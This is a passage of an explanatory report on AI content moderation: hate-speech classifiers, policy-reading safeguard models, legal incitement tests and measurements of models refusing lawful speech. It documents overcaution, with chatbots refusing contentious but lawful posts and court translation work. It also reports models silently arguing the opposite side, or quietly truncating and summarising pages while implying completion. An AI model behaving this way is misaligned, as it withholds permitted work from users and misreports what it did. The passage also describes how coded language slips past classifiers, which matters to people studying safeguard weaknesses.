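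A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to flag anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. If the reviewing model kept 90 percent of the 95 real violations and cleared 99 percent of the 9,999 false alarms, about 86 correct blocks and 100 wrong ones would remain. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to misread quotations, the reporter who quotes the townspeople may fail both checks.

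### What a label leaves out

A classifier that has learned mainly from words may not distinguish a migrant quoting the insults shouted at her from the neighbours who shouted them. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The labels were partly to blame, since human labellers called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers pointed out the dialect. In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases. Most of the classifiers they tested wrongly flagged the majority of posts that quoted hatred to condemn it, a common form of counter-speech. The classifiers also did badly on slurs that a group had reclaimed.

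Those classifiers are now obsolete, and it is hard to say how much better their successors are. Berezin and colleagues list the same failures in a 2026 paper, but they argue from earlier research and add no measurements. OpenAI's 2026 document gives accuracy by category but no error rates for dialect, quotation or reclaimed slurs. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically audited their classifier for fairness across demographic groups. The newer models were trained on far more text and probably handle quotation better, but developers have published little that would let outsiders check.

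The available figures show two continuing weaknesses. Llama Guard 4 detected only 43 percent of violations in seven languages other than English, against 69 percent in English, although its false alarm rate was also lower in those languages, at 3 percent. OpenAI says its moderation models may still react to the mere mention of a group. To reduce this, its researchers filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a real group, which made a hateful example, or an object such as a "black blanket", which made a harmless one. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The method teaches a classifier that the word "black" isn't hateful in itself, but not who may use a reclaimed slur.

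Coded hatred causes the opposite error. If the townspeople have started calling the hostel "the nest", a post saying "time to fumigate the nest" is a call to attack, but its words are about pest control. Relabelling helps only after someone at the company has learned the code, and by then the townspeople may have switched to a new one.

Giving the classifier context, such as earlier messages or the post that someone is replying to, should reduce both kinds of error. Berezin and colleagues think this doesn't go far enough, because the classifier still predicts a fixed label. They would instead measure toxicity by whether the audience perceives a violation of its norms and feels stress as a result. That may suit harassment, but it fits incitement poorly, because a crowd that already hates the migrants may be delighted by a call to attack them, and the people in the hostel may never hear it.

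### Classifiers that read the policy

Instead of training a classifier on labels, developers can give a language model the written policy when it checks a text. Llama Guard allows this in a small way through its editable category descriptions. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard specifically for this and released it for anyone to download in October 2025. The model takes a written policy and the content to check, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a decision. Developers can then change a rule by editing the policy, without collecting new examples and retraining. During a riot, a company could add a paragraph about the hostel in the morning and delete it a week later.

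Classifiers of this type may still need a threshold. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for them, the instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard require a risk score from 0 to 100 as well as a category, so someone still has to decide which scores lead to a block.

The accuracy is good but not outstanding. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model applied several policies at once and got credit only if it was right about all of them. The larger version got 46.3 percent of the texts right, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2 percent for an internal OpenAI tool. These scores are lower than the accuracy on individual policies would be. A model that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47 percent of the time.

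OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. It also concedes that reasoning is slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of the total. The model's written reasoning can help a developer understand why it blocked a text, but it may include invented material, such as language that doesn't reflect the policy. That makes it a weaker safeguard than a judge's published reasons.

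CoPE, the classifier that Chakrabarti and colleagues built, is much smaller and gives only a yes or a no. They trained it on policies that contradict one another. The mocking post, for instance, might violate a policy that bans all demeaning remarks but be acceptable under one that bans only threats. A model can't get both answers right by learning what hate speech usually looks like, so it has to use the policy. On hate speech, CoPE scored 91 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 87 percent for GPT-4o, a far larger model. On harassment, it scored only 73 percent. The researchers tested it on policies and texts held back from training, but these came from the same drafting process as the training material, which may have favoured CoPE.

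### How much the wording matters

A classifier that follows a written policy should produce the same labels when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues tested this at Spotify in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025). They had moderators label 2,115 playlist requests, then gave GPT-4o-mini the same policies in different styles. Accuracy was highest when the policies used bullet points and sections, and lowest when they were long-winded. Switching from plain text to a data format such as JSON also changed the results.

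Two of the policy versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent, but they produced different labels for some of the same requests. If each version produces the wrong label about 21 percent of the time, the two could disagree on anywhere from none to about 42 percent of requests, depending on how much their errors overlap. A small edit to a policy's punctuation may therefore determine whether a user's opinion piece gets through.

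Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to remove this problem before training CoPE. They drafted a policy, had a language model paraphrase it, and used an automated tool to label the same texts under both versions. Where the labels differed, they looked for the ambiguity and redrafted the policy. They accepted a policy once the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. Even at that standard, a paraphrase can change some labels. If each version flags 100 texts and 90 of those are the same, F1 is exactly 0.9 and 20 texts have different labels under the two versions.

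A playlist request is very different from a call to violence, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Still, Palla and colleagues recommend testing a range of plausible wordings and recording every change to the policy and the reason for it, which would be sensible for any model.

### Could the policy be a legal test?

The contrast between categories and legal tests is weaker for classifiers that take a written policy as input. A developer could give gpt-oss-safeguard the six Rabat factors as its policy, along with the whole conversation and a note that a crowd has gathered at the hostel. A conventional classifier would need thousands of labelled cases to learn the same test, and courts haven't decided that many.

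The classifier would still lack most of the facts about the speaker and the audience. Whether models can apply a legal definition accurately when they have those facts is a separate question.

Companies may also leave out rules that are difficult for a classifier to apply. Palla and colleagues warn that policies may come to favour what language models can process efficiently over rules that depend on context. CoPE is a mild example. To get consistent labels, Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded any policy that required a judgement about an author's intentions or the truth of a claim, and they wanted policies clear enough for independent readers to reach nearly identical conclusions. A ban on calls for violence against listed groups can meet that standard. The Rabat test would have been excluded because it requires a judgement about intent. It would also be hard to get such agreement on a test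 that weighs context, even among judges, who split ten to seven in *Perinçek*.

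## Can language models apply a legal test accurately?

Most of the direct evidence concerns German criminal law, because researchers in Germany have labelled social media posts by whether they break a particular statute. When models are simply told to apply the law, they tend to find nearly all the punishable posts but also flag many lawful ones. Splitting the offence into separate questions removed most of these false alarms in the best results, but it made some models miss at least half of the punishable posts.

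### Giving a model the law

Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) criticized existing detectors in *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* for not following any definition a regulator could enforce. They had legal experts label posts against eleven legal definitions. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) tested how well six language models could judge whether hateful posts were prosecutable. The models often relied on what they had learned in pretraining instead of the laws in their prompts.

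*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (2025), by Florian Ludwig, Torsten Zesch and Frederike Zufall, examines how much law a model needs to decide whether a post is incitement to hatred under section 130 of the German Criminal Code. To qualify, a post must attack a protected target in a certain way and be suited to disturbing the public peace. Some prompts gave only the title of the offence. Others quoted or simplified the statute, and the most concrete ones broke the offence into smaller questions.

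Giving language models more law did not help them apply a legal test. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher recount in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) that models with more abstract prompts did better than those with concrete ones. All the models fell well short of legal experts and could barely match laypeople who had been taught a labelling scheme. Ludwig and his co-authors found that models with abstract prompts often contradicted themselves, while models with concrete prompts were reasonably good at identifying the target group but struggled to classify the conduct.

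That last difficulty matters most for incitement. A post usually names its target or hints at it, so the first question is fairly easy. The conduct question separates contempt from incitement to hatred. A court would have to answer it for the post mocking the migrants in the hostel, and a model that can't answer it will treat that post much like the call to attack.

### Splitting the offence into questions

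The posts in these experiments come from a dataset that Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*. They argued that people without legal training could label posts consistently if they answered a series of simple questions instead of deciding whether a post was punishable. Their software did better when it learned to recognise the target group and the conduct separately.

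Rulemapping applies the same idea to language models. A lawyer draws the offence as a tree, with the question of guilt at the root and small yes-or-no questions at the ends of the branches. A model answers each small question using a short note on the relevant law. Ordinary software then combines the answers by fixed rules, so the model can't override the result when a post seems especially vile.

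A post counts as incitement to hatred only if it satisfies all three branches of the test: the conduct, the target and the threat to public peace. A single "yes" can be enough to satisfy a branch. The call to attack the hostel satisfies the conduct branch because it calls for violence, even if the model answers "no" when asked whether it incites hatred. The mocking post satisfies the target branch, but if the model answers "no" to every question about conduct, the software will classify the post as lawful.

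von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, gives a harder example. A post called Germans "potatoes" and a subhuman race that deserved "to be wiped out and replaced". It calls for violence, and Germans count as a protected national group. On von Cossel's analysis it is still not punishable, because a majority population doesn't face the realistic threat of exclusion that the public peace element requires. Another lawyer might disagree. The tree applies whichever view its author holds, and applies it every time.

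The experiment compared the tree with two ordinary prompts. With the short prompt, the model had to decide whether a post was punishable under section 130(1) without further information. The long prompt contained the statute, definitions of each element, an explanation of how the elements fit together, and an instruction to work through them in order. The model could still reach a conclusion that didn't follow from its own steps.

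The main test used 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. The table shows precision (the share of flagged posts that were punishable) and recall (the share of punishable posts that were flagged), based on the annotators' labels.

| Model | Tree: precision / recall | Long prompt: precision / recall | Short prompt: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
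| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

The published accuracy figures imply that only about 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. By that estimate, Mistral Large found about 71 of them with either the tree or the short prompt, but it wrongly flagged about 130 lawful posts with the short prompt and about 12 with the tree. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many punishable posts a model missed or how many lawful ones it flagged. A program that called every post lawful would be right about 91 percent of the time, and GPT-5 mini scored 92 percent with the tree while missing most of the punishable posts.

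von Cossel blames the false alarms on "scope drift", in which a model confuses offensiveness with illegality. For example, most of the ordinary prompts led models to flag Holocaust denial, sometimes because a post merely mentioned it. Denial is a crime under a different subsection of section 130, and the task covered only the first. A model that drifts in this way when it decides what to write would overblock, even with a careful legal definition in its instructions.

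The improvement in precision is large, but the comparison probably overstates the tree's advantage. The dataset's creators had annotators answer 15 small questions about each post, then used a logical rule to derive the label from the answers. The tree follows that procedure fairly closely, whereas a model answering in one step has to reach the same label in a different way. A legal researcher also spent four or five hours refining the tree on about 50 other posts. And von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, whose commercial software the experiment used.

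### How closely people agree

In these tests, a model can't be expected to agree with legal experts more often than they agree with one another. The section 130 dataset can't be used to measure how often experts agree, because only one expert labelled the subset that von Cossel used as a check.

The lay annotators often disagreed about which posts were punishable. They agreed on 868 of 1,000 posts, but most of those were plainly lawful. At least one annotator considered about 212 posts punishable, and both did for only about 80 of them, or 38 percent. Scoring one annotator against the other's labels, as if scoring a model, would give an F1 of about 0.55. Zufall and colleagues may still be right that simple questions make laypeople more consistent.

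Leaving out the 132 disputed posts made the main test easier. Scores were lower on the expert's 102 posts, which include disputed ones. With the tree, GPT-4o found eight of the nine punishable posts and raised five false alarms, compared with 22 false alarms with the long prompt. Mistral Large also found eight but raised seven false alarms, while GPT-5 mini found none of the nine. Nine posts are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that the tree's advantage over ordinary prompts holds on harder posts and that a precision of 0.86 is too optimistic for the tree.

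### The GermEval competitions

In the GermEval competitions, teams build systems for the same German-language task and submit answers for a hidden test set. *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (2025) describes a pilot with 11,551 tweets. The 2026 competition had 23,829 training tweets, all from a right-wing extremist network. KONVENS's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* (2026) lists its four subtasks: calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, positive statements about violence, and defamation.

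*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that won all four. The team trained nine language models on labelled examples (fine-tuning), and the models vote on each tweet. The competition used macro-F1, which averages the F1 of every label, so a label with 27 training examples counts as much as one with nearly 16,000. The last column below shows the score a program would get by always choosing the most common label, assuming the test set has the same label proportions as the training data.

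| Subtask | What the system decides | Winning score | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action | Whether a tweet calls for a specific action, lawful or not | 90 | 48 |
| Democratic order | Criticism, agitation, a subversive call, or none of these | 72 | 23 |
| Violence | Readiness for violence, a call to it, support, glorification, other, or none | 55 | 16 |
| Defamation | Whether a tweet meets the legal standard for insult or defamation | 83 | 47 |

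None of these scores measures how well a system recognises incitement. The call-to-action subtask is closest in form, but it counts "come to the demonstration on Saturday" the same as "burn down the hostel". The violence subtask has a label for calls to violence, but only 197 of about 16,400 training tweets have that label. The violence subtask's score is an average across six labels, so it doesn't show how many of those calls the system caught.

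Violence was also the subtask on which the team overestimated its performance. One of its systems scored 66 in internal tests but 51 on the hidden set. A developer could make the same mistake by testing a safeguard on data that resembles its training examples.

Prompting did worse than fine-tuning for every model on every subtask. Fine-tuning raised the score of the largest model tested, which has 128 billion parameters, by 7 points on calls to action and 36 points on attacks on the democratic order. This gap is a serious drawback for classifiers that rely on a written policy.

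Some of the errors may come from the labels. Ludwig and Altmann (2025), in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, tried several prompts on the democratic order subtask the year before. Their best prompt reached an F1 of 0.57 on a small balanced set, while the competition's winner scored 0.71 on the official one. Among the tweets that every model got wrong, half of those labeled "nothing" called for violence, including one that said "Someone should shoot him!" The annotators had chosen "nothing" because the violence wasn't clearly aimed at the government, and the models didn't apply that limit.

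The models' answers look more defensible on the tweets that annotators called subversive. The definition requires force, but about 64 percent of those that every model got wrong demanded the removal of the chancellor or the governing party without clearly suggesting it. One told people to encourage their family and friends to vote nationalist. Urging people to vote is lawful, and a model that doesn't label the tweet subversive may be applying the definition better than the annotators did.

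### Defamation and the missing context

Gnadt and colleagues worked on the defamation subtask, the only one in 2026 tied directly to an offence in the criminal code. Identifying defamation, like identifying incitement, requires applying a statute to a short text. Their four open-weight models tended to flag too many tweets, yet even in their best set-ups they each missed between 26 and 57 percent of the criminally relevant ones. A program that copied the label of the most similar training tweet beat the best set-ups of two of the four models.

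The best prompted model found 74 percent of the criminally relevant tweets, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. A smaller, fine-tuned model found only 43 percent, though 70 percent of its flags were correct. Their macro-F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.73 and 0.74. A developer comparing only these scores wouldn't know that the first model mostly overblocks and the second mostly underblocks.

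In this study, unlike the one by Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, concrete legal knowledge usually helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 when given only the titles of the offences, and 0.72 when given solved examples and asked a series of small questions. The examples may account for part of the gain, and defamation may be easier to break into small questions than incitement to hatred. Across both offences, it is hard to find a consistent benefit from adding legal text to a prompt, but there is better evidence for making the model answer separate questions.

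The best current models could probably score higher. Gnadt and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes and allowed only a few words of output, and most of the models in the Rulemapping experiment date from 2024 or 2025. Better reasoning might fix the confusion about which subsection covers Holocaust denial, but models would still lack any facts that a tweet doesn't contain.

When prompted to classify whether a tweet targeted a specific person or group, Gemma-4 26B responded 648 times with a request for more information instead of an answer. Many tweets used only "they" or "you", so the text often didn't contain the answer. The researchers left these responses out of the scores. When the prompt included solved examples, the model gave an answer far more often.

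Datasets of isolated posts test mainly one of the six legal factors, content and form. In the defamation subtask, both the annotators and the models worked from the text alone. The annotation scheme stops when a tweet makes a factual claim, because a court would need evidence about whether the claim was true. The section 130 labels cover the public peace, but neither an annotator nor a model can tell from a post how many people saw it or whether there was a crowd outside the hostel. They can infer intent only from the wording. High scores on these datasets would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model can judge intent, reach or likelihood, even when given good information about them.

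The posts are also finished messages that people wrote and, in most cases, published. A chatbot has to judge a request or its own unfinished draft, and a score on tweets doesn't show how well it would do that.

### Changing the definition or the persona

If a model applies the definition it receives, a new definition should change its answers in predictable ways. For *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions of hate speech and tested three of them on 500 posts from the social network Gab. Llama 3 scored an F1 of 0.67 with the dataset's own definition, 0.70 with a short one from Merriam-Webster, and 0.78 with a detailed one from the Macedonian Wikipedia. Switching definitions changed the model's answer on about a tenth of the posts.

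The order of the scores is odd, because the people who labelled the posts had followed the dataset's own approach to hate speech, so its definition should have worked best. In a further comparison, Llama 3 scored 0.74 both with a definition from Israeli law, which covers ethnicity, religion, race and colour, and with one from Syrian law, which mentions only race. A model that applied the Syrian definition literally would not have labelled religious hatred as hate speech. Korre and colleagues concluded that the models relied more on their own knowledge than on the definition, much as *Hate Speech According to the Law* had found with statutes.

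Telling a model to judge as a particular kind of person can have an even larger effect. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) told four small models to judge posts as each of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, two personas that differed in one trait gave opposite answers on 63 percent of about 20,000 tweets. The closest pair the researchers highlight disagreed on 8 percent.

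People also disagree about what counts as hate speech. In the researchers' survey of 293 students and staff, respondents of the most sensitive Myers–Briggs personality type called 67.5 percent of 20 sample texts hate speech, while those of a few other types called fewer than half of them hateful. The models exaggerated some of these differences. This matters whether or not Myers–Briggs types are good psychology, because a personality type doesn't change the law.

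Businesses routinely give chatbots a persona in the system prompt. A cheerful shopping assistant and a stern moderator could apply the same legal definition differently, even if no one intended it. Both studies used models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, and larger models are probably more consistent. A developer could check for this problem by running the same posts through each persona it plans to use.

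### When every element is required

A test that requires several elements can fail even if a model is good at recognising each one. Suppose that a text really is incitement, that the test has six required elements, as the Rabat test does on its strictest reading, and that the model recognises each element 90 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it recognises all six is

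0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

The model would miss 47 of every 100 true cases, even though it answers nine out of ten individual questions correctly. To find 90 of every 100 true cases, it would need to recognise each element about 98.3 percent of the time.

| Chance of recognising each element | All three of three elements | All six of six elements |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
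| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 98% | 94% | 89% |

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that fails to identify "the nest" as the townspeople's name for the hostel may misjudge the target, the conduct and the likelihood of harm together. The model would find 90 percent of true cases if all its misses fell on the same texts, but only 40 percent if no two fell on the same text. Any clustering of misses on the same texts would push the true figure above 53 percent.

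The same arithmetic also reduces false flags on lawful speech. Suppose the model wrongly detects an absent element 10 percent of the time. A text that meets five elements and lacks the sixth would be flagged in about 6 percent of cases (0.9⁵ × 0.1), and a text that lacks three would be flagged in fewer than one in a thousand. Criminal courts accept this tradeoff because they would rather acquit a guilty speaker than convict an innocent one. A test that requires every element therefore tends to underblock, and a company that uses it for refusals also adopts the courts' preference.

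This effect appears in the Rulemapping results, where OSS 120B found 95 percent of the punishable posts with the short prompt and 50 percent with the tree, while GPT-5 mini fell from 97 percent to 14. Von Cossel acknowledges that one wrong "no" on a required element defeats the whole classification. The risk is smaller when a branch can be satisfied in more than one way. If a post both incites hatred and calls for violence, and the model has an independent 90 percent chance of recognising each, it will recognise at least one 99 percent of the time.

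Von Cossel suggests replacing the yes-or-no answers with probabilities, so that a doubtful answer on one element wouldn't settle the matter. Another suggestion is to work in two stages, using an ordinary prompt to catch nearly all punishable posts and then the tree to remove false alarms before an expert reviews the rest. The expert would never see posts that the tree wrongly cleared, though, and if GPT-5 mini ran the tree, these would include most of the punishable posts caught in the first stage.

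## How much lawful speech do models refuse?

In tests, models have refused anywhere from none to more than 70 percent of controversial but apparently lawful requests, depending on the model, the kind of text requested and who wrote the prompts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had models in 2025 that refused less often than their models of early 2024. The evidence since then is mixed.

Researchers first measured overblocking with requests that only sound dangerous. XSTest, an early benchmark, has 250 handwritten harmless prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). OR-Bench added more than 80,000 software-generated prompts. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* that current models have largely solved XSTest but still refuse prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset. Benchmarks like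 these mostly test whether a model misunderstands a request, but a model can also refuse a request it understands, such as one for an unpopular opinion.

### The 2024 and 2025 prompt tests

In January 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama sent 28 prompts to each of six chatbots, on subjects such as abortion, systemic racism and whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. Ten prompts asked what arguments people make for a position, and 18 asked for a Facebook post arguing for one. The researchers left Cohere's Coral out of the scoring because its answers often made no sense or argued the opposite side.

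On average, the five chatbots supplied 94 percent of the requested arguments but only 39 percent of the posts. Anthropic's Claude 2 supplied every argument but wrote no posts, while AI21 Labs' chatbot wrote 16 of the 18 posts.

The same think tank ran a larger test in August and September 2025, when Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight models 24 argument prompts and 40 post prompts. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused, with the 2024 figure for developers tested in both years.

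| Model | Arguments refused, 2025 | Posts refused, 2025 | Posts refused, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 32% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | |

Refusals had become less common, but the percentages imply that the eight models together still refused about 74 of 320 posts, or 23 percent. They refused far fewer arguments, and each of those was on a subject that is politically sensitive in China.

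The two years' results aren't strictly comparable because the first test used free chatbots on the web, while the second sent a longer list of prompts directly to the models that paying customers got by default. Even so, a change in the prompts is unlikely to explain all of Claude's shift from writing none of the posts to writing more than half.

Developers' own tests can show lower refusal rates than these. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2 percent of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. In the 2025 test, Llama 4 refused 5 percent of all prompts. Both Llama 4 figures may be accurate, since Meta presumably used different prompts.

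### SpeechMap's results

SpeechMap, a volunteer project created by a pseudonymous developer, tests how models handle requests for contentious speech and covers many more models. dev.ua's *Developer creates test to "assess freedom of speech" in AI chatbots* says a judge model classifies each answer as complete, evasive or refused. By early 2026 the project had collected about 569,000 answers from 269 models; 64 percent of the answers were complete, 28 percent were refusals and 7 percent were evasive.

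Its results from early 2026 vary widely. xAI's Grok 4.20 gave complete answers to 98 percent of the prompts with reasoning on and 63 percent with it off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave complete answers to 51 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 29 percent without reasoning and 36 percent with it. Users of the same product can therefore get complete answers at quite different rates depending on whether reasoning is on, a setting that has nothing to do with speech.

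Claude Sonnet 4 had accepted 73 percent of the prompts in the 2025 test. Its successor may be stricter, or SpeechMap's prompts may request harsher material, and it's impossible to tell which from the two scores. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's models. Their acceptance rate rose from 71 to 80 percent between the Future of Free Speech tests, but dev.ua reported in April 2025 that they had become more reluctant to discuss politics by SpeechMap's measure.

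Developers can remove some refusals easily. When SpeechMap reported that Grok 4 Fast had completed only 78 percent of the benchmark's prompts, xAI changed the model's system prompt and asked for a retest. The completion rate rose to 94 percent with reasoning and 98 percent without. Because xAI didn't retrain the model, the original refusals probably didn't reflect a deep inability to tell lawful speech from unlawful speech.

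Refusals have also risen on some topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade users of harmful or fringe positions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15 to 20 percent of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, where earlier models had hardly ever refused. Arguing for a conspiracy theory is usually lawful, so part of this increase is overblocking, though many developers would defend it.

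### Tracking refusals over time

A single test can't detect later changes in what a model refuses. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, which repeats the same test every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political issues and asked models to repeat each page word for word. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent.

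Most of this apparent improvement comes from refusals that cited the page's length, which made up about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5 percent of GPT-5's. Without them, the two models' refusal rates would be almost equal, at roughly 1.2 and 1.1 percent. The researchers doubted that length was the real reason, because GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs on those grounds but repeated more than 380 longer pages.

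The system also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, which raised its rate for the category from zero to 20 percent. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but Dai and colleagues could only speculate about a connection.

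Percentages based on so few pages can vary a lot by chance, so the researchers ran some of the abortion prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1. It openly refused the main "Abortion" page 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular test. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. The increase seems real, but a single request could easily have missed it.

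A test of the model alone can also miss blocks that the product adds. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) shows that in July 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini gave standard refusals to prompts about elections. Dai and colleagues also ran the Wikipedia pages through OpenAI's moderation model, which flagged 2.4 percent of them, mostly for violence. One flagged page, about Joe Biden's family, described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

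### Refusals that look like answers

Some models avoid a request without saying so. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) designed a test to detect this. They sampled 50 headlines from 30 news sources popular in the United States and had language models turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side.

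None of the models openly refused a request. But when asked for a post on the "no" side, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 argued "yes" 22 percent of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, they argued "no" 11 and 13 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash argued the opposite side only 2 or 3 percent of the time, whichever side was requested.

Some of these reversals probably came from confusion. The prompt gave the models several questions at once and told them to find the arguments, then write a post that didn't mention the question. DeepSeek, for example, reversed a post arguing that event organisers needn't always put safety first, which isn't a particularly controversial opinion. But confusion doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o reversed four of the five posts arguing against free speech principles. All four models also reversed some posts on LGBT topics, including posts that would shame people for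 being bisexual. A developer could reasonably have its model refuse to write those, but a user who asks for one position and receives the opposite should at least be told.

It is harder to notice when a chatbot will argue only one side of an issue, because each user normally asks for one side. In the 2024 test, four of the five chatbots wrote a post supporting transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, and none wrote a post opposing it. A 2023 Gallup poll found that 69 percent of Americans thought transgender athletes should play only on teams matching their birth gender. Four chatbots also argued against an abortion ban, and none argued for one. On the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, four of the five refused to argue either side.

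Hedging is a milder problem. When Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked Inflection's chatbot, Pi, why some people oppose transgender women's participation, it used 55 words to give their reasons and 92 to argue that they were wrong. The researchers counted the answer as acceptable, and it did contain the information they asked for. It might satisfy a user preparing for a debate, but it would give a rather poor account to someone who wanted to understand the other side.

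Dai and colleagues found that models sometimes agreed to repeat a page and then stopped partway through or replaced it with a summary. The researchers call this deceptive. That seems fair when the model implies that it has done the task, but less so when it discloses what it left out. For example, GPT-5 refused to repeat a page on ethnic stereotypes, citing its derogatory material, and then offered a neutral summary.

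Users may learn little about which rule applied even when a model refuses openly. In tests with harmful prompts, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70 percent of the reasons models gave for not complying were ethical, and that 23 percent of refusals had no explanation. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warned in July 2026 that the many forms of refusal may confuse users.

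### Why posts fare worse than arguments

The gap between arguments and posts may have several causes. An argument prompt attributes the opinion to other people, so the model only has to report it, whereas a post puts the opinion in the user's own voice, usually with no sign that anyone disagrees. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also accepted answers that added counterarguments, which favours argument prompts because counterarguments fit naturally into a list of arguments but would spoil most Facebook posts.

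Greene and Shapiro partly removed this difference by asking for a definite position in both formats. GPT-4o took the wrong side in 3 percent of its direct "no" answers and 22 percent of its "no" posts. Gemini's rate was 3 percent for both, so the gap isn't inevitable in language models.

Extent, the Rabat factor concerned with reach, could justify such a gap only if the content is dangerous to begin with. The user probably plans to publish a post, which gives a model some reason to be more careful with it. But if a post about women's sport has practically no chance of moving any one reader to violence, showing it to 300 Facebook friends adds little risk. The hostel opinion piece should therefore be as acceptable in a post as in an essay.

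The likelihood factor gives a better reason for caution in a few cases, such as the mocking post when a crowd is already outside the hostel. But likelihood depends on what the post says and what is happening in the town, and the word "Facebook" in a prompt is weak evidence of either.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept that a company may want to make contentious posts slightly harder to produce, or to limit polarisation on social media. But posts on both sides of an issue contribute to polarisation, which is not the same as incitement.

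A post's reach can't explain why a model would help only one side, because posts for and against abortion could have the same audience. The likelihood of harm might explain it where one side's post attacks a vulnerable group. That argument has some merit for posts that blame Chinese people for Covid-19, but a post can allege a laboratory leak without blaming them. In 2024, three of the five chatbots refused to argue that there had been a leak but agreed to argue that there hadn't.

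### Refusals in a criminal court

Models can also refuse when nobody is advocating anything. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries of legal documents, some of which describe rape or child abuse in detail. Refusals and warnings were getting in the way of this work.

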